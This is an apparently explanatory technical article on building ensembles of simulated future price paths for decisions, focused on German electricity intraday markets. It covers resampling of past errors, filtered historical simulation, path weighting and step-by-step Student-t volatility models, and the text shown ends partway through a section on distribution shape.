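# Generating ensembles of future price paths for decision-making: resampling, step-by-step simulation, copulas and generative neural networks

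## What a price path ensemble is and why some decisions need one

A price path ensemble is a set of simulated sequences of future prices. Each sequence is one course the price could take over the coming hours or months, and together they show what a forecaster thinks may happen and how likely it is. Traders and plant operators use ensembles for decisions that depend on how a price moves from one moment to the next. Most of the direct evidence on ensembles comes from electricity markets, where the practice is young. In *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022) estimate that no more than 15% of articles in their field forecast intervals or distributions, and that even fewer forecast paths.

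### From a single number to a set of paths

The forecast horizon has $H$ time steps, and $y(h)$ is the price at step $h$. A *point forecast* gives a single number $\hat y(h)$ for each step, usually the expected price, though it can also be the median or another quantile.

A *marginal distribution* is the forecast distribution of the price at one step, taken alone:

$$F_h(x) = P\big(y(h) \le x\big).$$

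The price distribution $F_h$ gives, for example, the chance of a price below zero at step $h$. Many forecasters build it from a point forecast and that forecast's errors. If the price equals the point forecast $\hat y(h)$ plus an error with distribution $F_\varepsilon$, then $F_h(x) = F_\varepsilon(x - \hat y(h))$, which is the error distribution shifted by the point forecast.

The *joint distribution* covers all the steps at once:

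$$F(x_1, \dots, x_H) = P\big(y(1) \le x_1, \dots, y(H) \le x_H\big).$$

The joint distribution determines every marginal, but the reverse is not true, because the marginals don't specify how prices at different steps depend on each other.

A *price path* is one possible sequence of prices $y = (y(1), \dots, y(H))$, and a *path ensemble* is a collection of $M$ simulated paths $\hat y^{(1)}, \dots, \hat y^{(M)}$ that approximates the joint distribution of $y$. The ensemble can be arranged as a table with $M$ rows and $H$ columns, where each row is a path and each column is a sample from the marginal distribution at one time step. Shuffling the entries within each column independently leaves every marginal distribution unchanged but turns the rows into unrealistic price sequences.

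The table is useful because almost any question can be answered by averaging over its rows. Applying a trading rule to each path and averaging the results gives an estimate of the rule's expected profit. The share of paths in which an event happens gives an estimate of its probability. With $M$ independent paths, an estimated probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/M}$, so for an estimate of 5% the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 paths and 0.22 with 10,000. Maciejowska and colleagues note that a good approximation can take thousands or even millions of paths, which may require a lot of computing power. Adding paths reduces sampling error but does not correct mistakes in the simulator, such as the wrong dependence between steps.

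(One warning about vocabulary: forecasters also use "ensemble" for an average of several models' forecasts, which is a different thing.)

### Same marginals, different gains

Suppose the price at each of two time steps is 40 or 60 euros with equal probability. A trader sees the first price, may then buy or sell one unit, and must reverse the trade at the second price. The sensible rule is to buy at 40 and sell at 60. The profit from this rule depends entirely on how the second price relates to the first.

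If the two prices always match, the trader exits at the entry price and earns nothing. If they are independent, the second price averages 50 whatever the first one was, so buying at 40 or selling at 60 earns 10 on average. If they are always opposite, each trade earns 20 for certain.

| Relation between the prices | Probability of (40, 40) | (40, 60) | (60, 40) | (60, 60) | Trader's expected gain | Standard deviation of revenue from selling one unit at each step |
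|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always match | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 20 |
| Independent | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 10 | 14.1 |
| Always opposite | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

If the correlation between the two prices is $\rho$, the expected second price after a first price of 40 is $50 - 10\rho$, so the expected gain is $10(1-\rho)$. The marginals are the same for every $\rho$, with each price equally likely to be 40 or 60. A forecaster who issues only marginals would therefore issue the same forecast in every row of the table, and that forecast could be perfectly accurate each time.

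The dependence between the two prices raises expected earnings only for someone who can react to what has already happened. A trader who had to commit before seeing the first price would expect to earn zero in every row, since both prices average 50. A producer who sells one unit at each step expects 100 euros in every row, so the dependence doesn't change that producer's average revenue. It does change the risk, as the last column shows. Revenue varies between 80 and 120 euros when the prices match and is exactly 100 when they are opposite.

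### Which decisions need paths

More generally, anyone who commits in advance to delivering quantity $q_h$ at each step $h$ has an expected revenue of $\sum_h q_h\,E[y(h)]$, and point forecasts of the mean prices are enough to compute it. If the payoff at each step is a more complicated function of that step's price alone, such as a contract that pays out only above a price cap, computing its expected value requires each price's marginal distribution but not the dependence between steps.

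A decision needs price paths when the payoff depends on several prices in some way other than a plain sum, when the decision-maker can react along the way, or when the risk of the total matters. For example, a seller who must choose the selling time now, and who cares only about the average price, needs only the mean price at each possible time. If the seller can watch the market before choosing, the value of waiting depends on what a low price now implies about later prices. A battery operator has a harder version of this problem, because energy sold in one hour is no longer available in the next.

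Runs of similar prices are the simplest case. Suppose each of six consecutive hours has a 30% chance of a negative price. The chance that all six are negative is $0.3^6$, or about 0.07%, if the hours are independent, but 30% if they always turn negative together. A forecaster can't tell from the marginals alone which figure is nearer the truth.

Maciejowska and colleagues illustrate the need for paths with a German subsidy rule under which renewable producers could lose support if the electricity spot price was negative for six hours in a row. Ritter, Dünzen and colleagues (2026), in *Marktintegration kleiner Photovoltaik-Dachanlagen*, trace the rule to the 2014 version of the Renewable Energy Sources Act. The rule cut the support payment to zero for plants that started up from 2016 on, except those below 500 kilowatts.

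The German grid operators publish the outcome hour by hour in their *Negative spot market price* tables. On Saturday 28 June 2025 the price was negative from 11:00 to 17:00, exactly six hours, and plants under the six-hour rule lost support for all of them. If the price in one of the middle hours had been zero or above, those plants would have lost nothing. Three days earlier the price was negative only from noon to 15:00. Plants under a later three-hour version of the rule lost support for those hours, but plants under the six-hour version kept theirs.

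As these tables suggest, lawmakers have tightened the rule in stages. For solar plants of at least 400 kilowatts that started up from 2023, the threshold was four hours in 2023 and three in 2024 and 2025, according to LfL (2025), the Bavarian state's agricultural research centre. A law of February 2025 then removed the threshold for new plants. *Vermarktung von Strom aus erneuerbaren Energien* (König and Papke, 2025) explains that these plants lose support from the first quarter-hour with a negative price, although those below 100 kilowatts fall under the rule only once they have a smart meter. Plants below 2 kilowatts are exempt for now. Older plants generally keep the terms under which they started, and since support lasts 20 years, the six-hour condition will still matter to some owners in the mid-2030s. The provision may change again. BDEW, the energy industry's association, lists amendments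 to it in comments on a ministry draft of June 2026, and taz's *Einigung bei Energiegesetzen* (2026), published on 30 November, reports a political agreement on the energy laws.

The 2025 change simplifies the forecaster's task. The expected support that a new plant loses is now the sum over quarter-hours of planned output times the support rate times the probability of a negative price. The marginal price distribution for each quarter-hour is enough to calculate this, at least if the plant has no storage and its output is known, but it is not enough under the older rules.

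Treating the hours as independent understates how often negative prices occur in runs. Ritter and colleagues counted 457 hours of negative German day-ahead prices in 2024, and the grid operators report 425 hours without support under the three-hour rule, so about 93% of the negative hours fell in runs of three or more. If every hour of the year had had the same independent chance of a negative price, only about four of the 457 would have fallen in such runs. This comparison exaggerates the role of dependence, because some of the clustering is predictable. Negative prices cluster around midday on sunny, low-demand weekends, and good marginals already vary with the hour and the forecast weather. Only a joint distribution can express the rest, such as a whole afternoon turning out sunnier than expected.

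### The German intraday market

The subsidy rule concerns a path across delivery periods, meaning the prices of successive hours of electricity. Most studies that test path ensembles instead follow the price of a single delivery hour as it changes while people trade it.

Electricity for a given hour first sells in the day-ahead auction, which closes around noon on the previous day and sets one price for each delivery period. Forecasts of wind, sun and demand then change and power plants fail, so firms adjust their positions on the continuous intraday market, where a trade takes place whenever a buyer's and a seller's orders match. Each delivery hour is a separate product with its own order book, and half-hours and quarter-hours trade as well. *Ensemble Forecasting for Intraday Electricity Prices* (Narajewski and Ziel, 2020) gives 15:00 on the day before delivery as the opening time for hourly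 products, while *Probabilistic intraday electricity price forecasting using generative machine learning* (Chen, Lerch and colleagues, 2025) gives 16:00. Both papers report that trading across the whole German market stops 30 minutes before delivery, and that firms can then trade only within a control zone, the area that one transmission operator balances, until five minutes before delivery.

Most of the activity comes in the last three or four hours. Trades arrive at irregular moments, so researchers cut this stretch into subperiods of equal length and compute the volume-weighted average price (VWAP) of each:

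$$\text{VWAP} = \frac{\sum_k V_k P_k}{\sum_k V_k},$$

where $V_k$ and $P_k$ are the volume and price of the $k$-th trade in the subperiod. Chen and colleagues use ten subperiods of 15 minutes, from three hours to 30 minutes before delivery, so that $H = 10$. They shorten the first to ten minutes, which leaves five for collecting data and running the model. Narajewski and Ziel use five-minute subperiods and get paths of 31 prices. At that resolution some subperiods contain no trade at all, especially for night and morning hours, and the previous average then carries over.

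The best-known summary of these final hours is the ID3 index, the volume-weighted average price over the last three hours before delivery. Sources differ on the exact window. Narajewski and Ziel count only trades up to 30 minutes before delivery, while Chen and colleagues include all twelve quarter-hours. Much of the forecasting literature predicts the index, which is reasonable for someone who wants a reference price, but the average hides the price movements a trader could act on. With equal volumes throughout, a price that stays at 50 and a price that climbs steadily from 40 to 60 give the same ID3, but a seller would gain by waiting only in the second case.

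The market is large and growing. *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading in continuous markets* (Puć and Janczura, 2026) reports 171 terawatt-hours of continuous intraday trading on the exchange EPEX SPOT in 2024 and 188 in 2025. For the first half of 2026, EEX Group (2026), to which the exchange belongs, reports 137.7 terawatt-hours on all its EPEX intraday markets, up 15% on a year earlier, compared with 388.2 in the day-ahead auctions. These totals cover every country in which EPEX operates, not just Germany. The price data in the three path studies run from 2015 to 2020, before the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and before the day-ahead auction moved to quarter-hourly prices on 1 October 2025, so the studies' numerical results may not apply unchanged to today's market.

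Narajewski and Ziel start from evidence that the hourly German market is weak-form efficient, meaning that past prices are little help in predicting the direction of the next change. This is another reason for caution about how much a trader can earn by using an ensemble. If the market were exactly efficient in this sense, the best forecast of every later price would be the current one, and a trader's expected gain would be zero, as in the first row of the table above. An ensemble could still describe risk, because the spread of possible prices varies with the hour and the time left to delivery, but no timing rule based on past prices would make money on average. Some later studies have produced more accurate forecasts than the most recent price alone, typically by combining it with a statistical model, so a modest timing profit remains possible.

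### Four ways to build an ensemble

Resampling takes whole sequences of past prices, or of past forecast errors that it adds to today's point forecast, so the paths keep the dependence between steps found in the past data. Step-by-step simulation fits a model of the next price change given the path so far, then draws random changes from it one at a time until the path is complete. The copula method forecasts the price distribution at each step separately, then links these distributions with a copula, a function that describes only the dependence between them. A generative neural network turns random noise and market data directly into complete paths. Some versions train the network by scoring whole paths against the prices that occurred.

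## Resampling past price paths and past forecast errors

The simplest form of resampling applies past price changes to the current price and needs no forecasting model. A more elaborate form applies a forecasting model's past errors to its current forecast.

### Adding past price changes to the latest price

Narajewski and Ziel use the simplest version as a benchmark, which they call the naive model. For one delivery hour it works like this:

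1. For each of the past 365 days, record the 31 price changes from one five-minute subperiod to the next in the final hours of trading.
2. Draw one of those days at random, with equal probabilities.
3. Add that day's changes, one after another, to the latest price observed today.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough paths, for example 1,000.

If $P_0$ is the latest price and $\Delta_j^{(d)}$ is the change at step $j$ on the drawn day $d$, the path is

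$$\hat y(h) = P_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{h} \Delta_j^{(d)}.$$

A single draw supplies the whole path. If the price on day $d$ fell early and then recovered, the simulated price does the same.

Copying changes works better than copying price levels because electricity for 18:00 today and for 18:00 on a day last spring are different products, sold under different weather and demand. Suppose the latest price is 80 euros, and on the drawn day the price went from 40 to 43 to 41. Copying the changes gives 83 and then 81, whereas copying the levels would make today's price drop to 43 at once. In finance, forecasters usually resample percentage returns, but electricity prices can be zero or negative, which makes percentage changes undefined or misleading, so changes in euros are safer.

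The average change comes along too. If prices tended to rise towards delivery over the past year, the ensemble will slope upwards.

### Adding past errors to a new forecast

Historical simulation starts from a point forecast. The error path of past day $i$ is the observed path minus the path forecast for that day, and the forecaster adds it to today's forecast:

$$e^{(i)} = y_i - \hat y_i, \qquad \hat y^{(i)} = \hat y + e^{(i)}.$$

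The forecaster collects the error paths from a window of past days, then repeatedly draws one at random and adds the whole path to the new forecast. The following example has three time steps and two past error paths, A and B.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 50 | 52 | 55 |
| Error path A | +3 | +4 | +6 |
| Error path B | −2 | −1 | −5 |
| Forecast plus A | 53 | 56 | 61 |
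| Forecast plus B | 48 | 51 | 50 |
| Errors drawn separately (A, B, A) | 53 | 51 | 61 |

On both past days, the error kept its sign throughout. Drawing each step's error separately breaks this pattern and can produce a path that dips to 51 and then jumps by ten euros, though neither day had such a jump. Two error paths and three steps give eight combinations, six of which never occurred. A trader who waits for those jumps will notice the mistake, but a forecaster who checks one step at a time won't, because the marginal distributions are the same either way.

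The LASSO bootstrap of Chen and colleagues is historical simulation with LASSO regression as the forecasting model. LASSO sets the coefficients of unhelpful inputs to zero, and a bootstrap is a random draw from past data with replacement. They fit a separate regression for each of their ten subperiods, using data from the preceding 396 days and 102 candidate inputs such as recent prices, load and wind. They then draw from the error paths for the same delivery hour over the preceding 240 days and add each draw to the new forecast. Both windows move forward one day at a time.

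The dates of the windows show that the 240 days of errors come from forecasts of days that the regression had not yet been fitted to. This is good practice but needs a lot of data, since 396 plus 240 days must pass before the first ensemble. Puć and Janczura instead use in-sample errors, which are errors on the same days they used to fit the model. Fitting makes these errors small, so the resulting ensemble is likely to be too narrow.

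The sign of the error also needs care. Chen and colleagues write the error as forecast minus observed and then add it to the new forecast. As written, if the price was 40 euros above the forecast on a past day, the resulting path is 40 euros below the new forecast. The problem would not show if the errors were symmetric, but if past errors include rare upward spikes, the ensemble will contain rare crashes instead. The reversed sign also doubles any bias. If a model's forecasts are 2 euros too high on average, adding observed-minus-forecast errors corrects this, while adding the reverse leaves the paths 4 euros too high. The formula may be a slip in the write-up, but a correct implementation needs to add observed minus forecast.

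### How far back to draw

A short window keeps the sample close to current conditions, while a long one contains more paths and more rare events. Puć and Janczura compared three windows on quarter-hourly products in the German intraday market, using 2020 as the test year. They drew from the last 28 days, the last 182 days, or everything since January 2019 (about one year of data at the start of the test and two at the end). They measured the error of the ensemble's median path and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which scores the marginal distribution at each step; lower is better for both.

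| Window | Naive: median error | Naive: CRPS | Historical simulation: median error | Historical simulation: CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 days | 5.050 | 1.995 | 4.979 | 2.090 |
| 182 days | 4.991 | 1.953 | 4.960 | 2.052 |
| All data | 4.982 | 1.947 | 4.955 | 2.049 |

The 28-day window's CRPS was 2.5% worse than the full window's for the naive ensemble and 2% worse for historical simulation. With 28 paths, each has a probability of 3.6%, so the ensemble gives almost no information about rarer outcomes. Extending the window from 182 days to the full window made very little difference. The 182-day window had a slightly better CRPS only when historical simulation used a selected subset of the past paths.

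These results suggest that half a year is enough and a month is too little, at least for the marginals. Because the CRPS ignores dependence between steps, the scores can't be used to tell which window gives the most realistic paths. The test year also came before the energy crisis, during which errors from a calmer year would have been a poor guide.

### Rescaling the past to current volatility

A long window responds slowly when the market changes. If forecast errors doubled in size 24 days ago, 90% of the paths drawn from a 240-day window still come from the calmer period.

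Banks resample past returns to estimate value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only, say, 1% of days. *The Hidden Dangers of Historical Simulation* (Pritsker, 2001) examines how this estimate responded to the stock market crash of 19 October 1987. With 250 equally weighted days, the 1% VaR is the third-worst return in the window. The crash became the worst return and pushed the previous second-worst into third place, but that return was about the same size as the one it replaced. The estimated risk of holding the S&P 500 was therefore almost the same the day after the crash as before it.

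Giving recent days more weight only partly helps. Pritsker tested a scheme in which weights shrink by 1% or 3% with each day further back. After a crash, the estimated risk for an investor who owned the shares jumped to the size of the crash. It didn't change for an investor who had bet on a fall, because the crash was a gain for that investor and the scheme didn't make large price rises more probable. Similarly, a price ensemble weighted this way contains more drops after a sudden drop but no more spikes, even though a turbulent market makes both more likely.

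Filtered historical simulation deals with this by changing the size of past errors instead of their probability. Applied to a whole error path, the rule is

$$\tilde e^{(i)} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{now}}}{\sigma_i}\, e^{(i)},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the volatility expected just before past day $i$'s path began and $\sigma_{\text{now}}$ is the volatility expected today. If error path B came from a day with an expected volatility of 3 euros and today's figure is 6, then (−2, −1, −5) becomes (−4, −2, −10), and the simulated path is (48 − 2, 51 − 1, 50 − 5), or (46, 50, 45). Using one ratio for the whole path keeps its shape.

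The volatility estimate can come from a statistical model or from the market. *Discriminating modelling approaches for Point in Time Economic Scenario Generation* (2021) applies the rule to daily S&P 500 returns using the VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices. It multiplies each past return by today's VIX and divides it by the VIX on the day of that return. *Deep Generative Modeling for Financial Time Series with Application in VaR* (2024) describes a version that draws from the last 251 daily returns, rescaled with a statistical estimate of volatility.

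The original method updates the volatility along the path as well. Barone-Adesi, Giannopoulos and Vosper (1999), in *VaR Without Correlations for Portfolios of Derivative Securities*, use a GARCH model, in which the variance $h_t$ of the next return depends on the last shock $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ and the last variance:

$$h_t = \omega + \alpha(\varepsilon_{t-1} + \gamma)^2 + \beta h_{t-1}.$$

They divide every past shock by its own volatility $\sqrt{h_t}$, draw one of these standardised shocks, and multiply it by the current volatility to get the next simulated shock. The equation above then uses this shock to calculate the following day's volatility.

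Their worked example starts with a German government bond future at 97.39 on 21 February 1996 and an expected daily volatility of 0.589%. The first draw is a standardised shock of −1.156, from 13 January 1994, which becomes −0.68% when multiplied by that volatility. Together with a small carry-over from the previous day's return, this takes the price to 96.54. The fall raises the next day's volatility to 0.611%. A second draw of +0.931, from November 1995, then becomes +0.57% and takes the price to 97.45.

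Each simulated day uses shocks from a different past date, so the dependence between days comes from the GARCH model, not the historical sequence. The method still draws the shocks to different assets from the same date, which preserves how the assets move together.

Drawing past shocks makes sense even after this adjustment, because the standardised shocks still don't follow a normal distribution. *Comparative Evaluation of VaR Models* (2025) finds that they have more extreme values in both tails than a normal distribution, especially among losses.

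GARCH is awkward to apply to intraday electricity prices. Narajewski and Ziel point out that each product has 31 five-minute prices, followed by a gap of about 21 hours before prices for a different delivery day begin. A forecaster can instead estimate $\sigma_i$ from information available before each path began, such as the delivery hour, recent price swings, and wind and solar forecasts.

### Favouring past days that resemble today

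Volatility is only one respect in which a past day can resemble the present. A more general approach describes the situation before each path with a list of numbers $s_i$, compares it with today's list $s$, and gives similar days more weight:

$$w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert s_i - s\rVert^2}{2\eta^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\eta$ sets how strict the comparison is. If it is very large, all days count equally and the ensemble does not reflect current conditions, while a very small bandwidth gives one or two days nearly all the weight. A useful check is the effective number of paths, $1/\sum_i w_i^2$, where the weights $w_i$ sum to one. If one path has a weight of 50% and fifty others have 1% each, the ensemble has 51 paths but an effective number of about four.

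Close matches become rare very quickly as the list of numbers gets longer. Morel, Mallat and Bouchaud (2023), in *Path Shadowing Monte-Carlo*, argue that the real history of the S&P 500 contains almost no past paths close enough to be useful. They therefore fit a model to daily prices from 2000 to 2014, use it to generate 32,768 artificial series of the same length, and search those instead. The model reproduces chosen statistics of the real series, such as the clustering of large moves, and is otherwise as random as possible. The artificial series contain about 115 million overlapping stretches of 276 days, each with 126 days of "past" and 150 days of "future".

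For a given date, the method finds the 50,000 stretches whose pasts best match, or "shadow", the real past, and averages over their futures with the weights above. To keep the comparison manageable, Morel and colleagues reduce each past to 34 numbers. These are the price changes over increasingly long periods up to the present, with the changes over long periods scaled down.

In forecasts of how much the S&P 500 would fluctuate between 2015 and March 2023, path shadowing explained 33% of the variation over 25 days, against 29% for a strong rival model that forecasts volatility directly from past returns. Over one day the rival was better, with 36% against 32%, and over 150 days path shadowing explained only 1%. The test did not cover the direction of price moves, which someone timing a sale would most like to know. Because the method relies on a large artificial sample, any mistake in the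 model that generates the sample passes into the forecast.

Puć and Janczura use this idea to update an ensemble during trading. They compare the prices observed so far with the start of each simulated path and give more weight to the paths that are closer. In the simplest version, a path's weight is inversely proportional to its average distance from the observed prices. Suppose the ensemble consists of the two paths from the earlier table, (53, 56, 61) and (48, 51, 50), and the first observed price is 52. The distances are 1 and 4, so the weights become 80% and 20%, and the expected price at step 3 rises from 55.5 to 58.8.

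The other version uses an exponential weighting like the one above, but gives recent prices more weight and becomes stricter when the original median forecast has been inaccurate. Neither version requires rerunning the forecasting model, which is useful for traders who buy their forecasts. But reweighting can't create new paths, so if the price moves outside the whole ensemble, most of the weight goes to the path closest to the observed prices.

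### Resampling errors in load, wind and solar forecasts

A price forecast can miss because the weather or demand differs from what forecasters expected. Puć and Janczura therefore also resample errors in these inputs and let the price model translate them into prices. For each past day $i$ they take the latest known error in, say, the wind forecast, $\delta_{\text{known}}^{(i)}$, and the error that followed at each later step, $\delta_{\text{future}}^{(i)}(h)$. The scenario is the difference between them:

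$$\Delta^{(i)}(h) = \delta_{\text{known}}^{(i)} - \delta_{\text{future}}^{(i)}(h).$$

Suppose wind output on a past day was 300 megawatts above its forecast at the latest reading and 500 megawatts below it two hours later. The difference is 800 megawatts, a large loss of wind power relative to the forecast that the latest reading did not indicate. Taking differences also removes lasting bias, because the error in a load forecast that is too low by the same amount all day cancels out.

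The forecasters feed each such scenario into today's price model, a support vector regression that predicts by comparing today's inputs with past examples. Each scenario produces one price path. The dependence between steps comes from how errors in the wind, sun and load forecasts develop over time, so a trader can see what would cause a given path.

However, the paths are too similar to one another. When Puć and Janczura added paths one by one until the distribution stabilized, they typically needed 87 with historical simulation but only 27 with these scenarios. The median path was slightly more accurate than under historical simulation, with an error of 4.938 against 4.955, but the CRPS was about 10% worse, at 2.247 against 2.049, with most of the deterioration in the tails.

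One reason is that the price model reacts only weakly to changes in wind, sun and load. A more basic reason follows from splitting the variance of the price $y$ into two parts, where $Z$ stands for the errors in the three inputs:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(E[y \mid Z]\big) + E\big[\operatorname{Var}(y \mid Z)\big].$$

The price model returns roughly a typical price for given wind, sun and load, so the scenarios reproduce only the price variation that comes from those inputs. They omit the variation that remains when the inputs are known, for example because a power plant fails or few traders are active. Historical simulation includes both, since a past price error reflects every source of error that day.

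An obvious remedy is to add a resampled price error to each path, though Puć and Janczura don't test this. The errors should come from model runs that used the actual wind, sun and load, because otherwise the ensemble would count the uncertainty in these inputs twice.

### What past days cannot supply

Resampling adds past forecast errors to a new forecast, so it can produce prices that have never occurred, but no error larger than the largest in the sample unless the errors are rescaled. An event with a 0.5% chance on any given day has a 30% chance of being absent from a 240-day window and an 87% chance for a 28-day one.

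Drawing more paths doesn't add information beyond what is in the original sample. A thousand draws from 365 days contain about 341 different days on average. With 240 error paths, a forecaster might as well use each one once. If the days are independent, a probability of 5% estimated from those 240 paths has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, however many draws the ensemble contains.

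Combining shocks from different dates, as Barone-Adesi and colleagues do, produces far more distinct paths but doesn't remove the limit on extremes. Pritsker tested their method on simulated exchange rates, for which the true risk is known, and gave it the correct volatility model. With 500 days of shocks, the method understated the ten-day 1% VaR about two-thirds of the time, by about 10% on average.

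The likely cause is that a sample of 500 shocks has none beyond roughly the most extreme 0.2% on either side. Over ten days, the chance that at least one real shock falls outside that range is $1 - 0.996^{10}$, or about 4%. Such a shock also raises volatility on the following days, so the missing paths matter a great deal for the worst 1% of outcomes. Pritsker suggests using a longer history, which includes older market conditions, or adding extreme shocks from a distribution fitted to the data.

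## Simulating prices one step at a time

A forecaster can also build a path one price change at a time. They forecast a probability distribution for the next change, draw a value from it, add that value to the current price, and then forecast the following change as if the simulated price had occurred. Repeating this to the end of the horizon gives one path. Filtered historical simulation also works this way, but it draws its shocks from past data. The models below draw them from a fitted distribution, so a path can contain a larger shock than any in the sample.

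Working in steps loses nothing in principle, because any joint distribution splits into a chain of conditional ones:

$$f(y(1),\dots,y(H)) = f(y(1))\prod_{h=2}^{H} f\big(y(h)\mid y(1),\dots,y(h-1)\big).$$

If every conditional distribution is right, the paths have the right joint distribution. The forecaster does not have to specify how the price at step 3 relates to the price at step 20, because the recursion determines this.

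### How the recursion creates dependence

Prices at different steps are dependent even if the changes are independent. The price at step 31 includes the same first ten changes as the price at step 10. If all changes have the same variance, the correlation between these two prices, given the starting price, is $\sqrt{10/31}$, or about 0.57.

The recursion can also link the sizes of successive changes. Suppose the standard deviation of the next change, its scale, is

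$$\sigma_{t} = 0.5 + 0.4\,|\Delta P_{t-1}|.$$

The scale is 0.9 after a change of 1 euro and 1.7 after a change of 3 euros. The table below shows two simulated paths that start at 50 euros after a change of 1 euro. At each step, a path draws a shock, measured in units of the current scale. The two paths draw different shocks at the first step and the same shock at the second.

| | First scale | First shock | Price | Second scale | Second shock | Price |
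|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.90 | +0.5 | 50.45 | 0.68 | −1 | 49.77 |
| Path B | 0.90 | −3 | 47.30 | 1.58 | −1 | 45.72 |

The second shock is the same in both paths, but it moves path B more than twice as far as path A. Large changes tend to follow large changes, a pattern called volatility clustering. The direction of the next change is still unpredictable, so after its fall, path B is as likely to rise sharply as to fall again.

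In this example the effect fades quickly. A normally distributed shock has an average size of about 0.8, so on average 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of any extra scale carries over to the next step. About 3% is left after three steps. Turbulence in real prices lasts longer, and a model must use more than one past change to reproduce it.

### Narajewski and Ziel's model

Narajewski and Ziel fit a separate model for each of the 24 delivery hours. Because a five-minute subperiod may contain no trade, they give a price change of exactly zero its own probability:

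$$\Delta P_t \sim (1-\pi_t)\,\delta_0 + \pi_t\; t(\mu_t,\sigma_t,\nu).$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the probability of at least one trade, and $\delta_0$ is a distribution that always gives zero. The last part is a Student-t distribution with mean $\mu_t$, standard deviation $\sigma_t$ and $\nu$ degrees of freedom. It resembles a normal distribution but has heavier tails, especially when $\nu$ is small. The estimates of $\nu$ range from about 3.7 to 6.6. With $\nu = 4$, a change of more than five standard deviations happens about once in 470 draws, compared with once in 1.7 million for a normal distribution.

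**The probability of a trade** comes from a logistic model,

$$\log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k x_{k,t},$$

which keeps $\pi_t$ between 0 and 1. Its 60 inputs $x_{k,t}$ include recent price changes, recent trading activity, the time to delivery, the weekday, and day-ahead forecasts of load, wind and solar output. LASSO removes the unhelpful ones.

**The mean** depends only on the last three price changes, because other inputs had no significant effect:

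$$\mu_t = \beta_1\Delta P_{t-1} + \beta_2\Delta P_{t-2} + \beta_3\Delta P_{t-3}.$$

**The scale** has the richest equation:

$$g(\sigma_t) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{6}\beta_j|\Delta P_{t-j}| + \beta_7\sum_{j=7}^{12}|\Delta P_{t-j}| + h_1(P_{t-1}) + h_2(t) + \text{other inputs}.$$

The twelve past changes cover an hour of trading. The functions $h_1$ and $h_2$ are smooth curves, estimated from the data, that describe the effects of the price level and the time to delivery. The other inputs are the weekday, the load, wind and solar forecasts, and whether anyone traded in the last two subperiods.

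The function $g$ equals $\log\sigma$ up to $\sigma = 1$ and $\sigma - 1$ above it. If the right-hand side equals 3, the scale is 4, whereas an ordinary logarithm would give $e^3$, or about 20. With the logarithm, one large simulated change could produce a very large scale at the next step, and then an even larger change.

In the first year of data, volatility rose after large recent price changes, at extreme prices and when the onshore wind forecast was high. It also rose sharply in the last half hour before the national market closed. Volatility varied little with the load forecast, or with price between 0 and 50 euros.

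To simulate a path, the forecaster proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate $\pi_t$, $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ from the latest prices and the other inputs.
2. Draw whether a trade takes place.
3. If it does, draw a price change from the Student-t distribution. Otherwise, set the change to zero.
4. Add the change to the price, and update the recent changes, the price level and the trading record.
5. Return to step 1 until the path has 31 prices.

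All paths share the same parameters at the first step. From the second step on, each path needs its own, so 1,000 paths for each of the 24 hours require about 720,000 sets of parameters per delivery day.

### Which parts of the model helped

Narajewski and Ziel trained each model on 365 days, forecast the following day, and then moved the window forward a day, repeating this for 1,173 test days. They made each forecast 185 minutes before delivery. Their main measure is the energy score, which extends the CRPS to whole paths (lower is better). The table also shows the share of observed prices that fell inside the ensembles' 50% and 90% intervals.

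| Model | Energy score | Inside 50% interval | Inside 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian random walk | 18.898 | 80.3% | 96.7% |
| Student-t random walk | 16.999 | 69.9% | 95.8% |
| Modelled trading probability, constant scale, zero mean | 17.092 | 69.2% | 95.7% |
| Same, with modelled mean | 17.284 | 71.2% | 96.2% |
| Same, with modelled scale but zero mean | 15.965 | 53.3% | 91.7% |
| Full model | 15.956 | 54.8% | 92.8% |
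| Naive ensemble of past price changes | 16.428 | 49.0% | 89.2% |

Replacing the normal distribution with a Student-t brought a large improvement. A few extreme changes in the training data for the hours from 14:00 to 16:00 had inflated the normal distribution's variance, which made almost every path in those hours too volatile.

Modelling the scale lowered the score by another 1.13 points. A constant scale averages over quiet and turbulent periods, so its intervals are too wide most of the time. Modelling the mean made the score slightly worse with a constant scale and improved it by a statistically insignificant 0.009 with a modelled one. Modelling the probability of a trade didn't help either, and it has probably become even less useful, because by 2019, 98% of the five-minute subperiods contained a trade, up from 82% in 2016 (Hirsch and Ziel, 2022, *Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday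 Power Markets*).

The full model beat the naive ensemble by 2.9%, a modest gain for a much more complex model. The improvement came from the tails, where errors in the most extreme quantiles were 25% to 30% lower. The median path was hardly more accurate. The full model's intervals were still too wide, and the naive ensemble's 50% and 90% intervals were closer to their targets.

The weak mean equation limits how a trader can use these paths. In the zero-mean version, the expected change at each step is zero whatever came before it, as in an exactly efficient market, so the paths show only the risk of waiting. The full model's three small mean terms change this only slightly.

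### Modelling the shape of the distribution

Hirsch and Ziel extend the model by letting the skewness and the heaviness of the tails vary with market conditions as well. Their framework, known as GAMLSS (generalized additive models for location, scale and shape), has a separate regression for each parameter of the distribution. They compare a skewed Student-t distribution with Johnson's $S_U$ distribution, which transforms a standard normal draw $Z$. In its original form it is

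$$\Delta P = \mu + \sigma\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{Z-\nu}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\nu$ now controls the skewness and $\tau$ the tails. The hyperbolic sine is nearly a straight line around zero but grows exponentially further out. With $\mu = \nu = 0$ and $\sigma = \tau = 1$, a draw of 1 gives a change of 1.2 euros, and a draw of 4 gives one of 27 euros.

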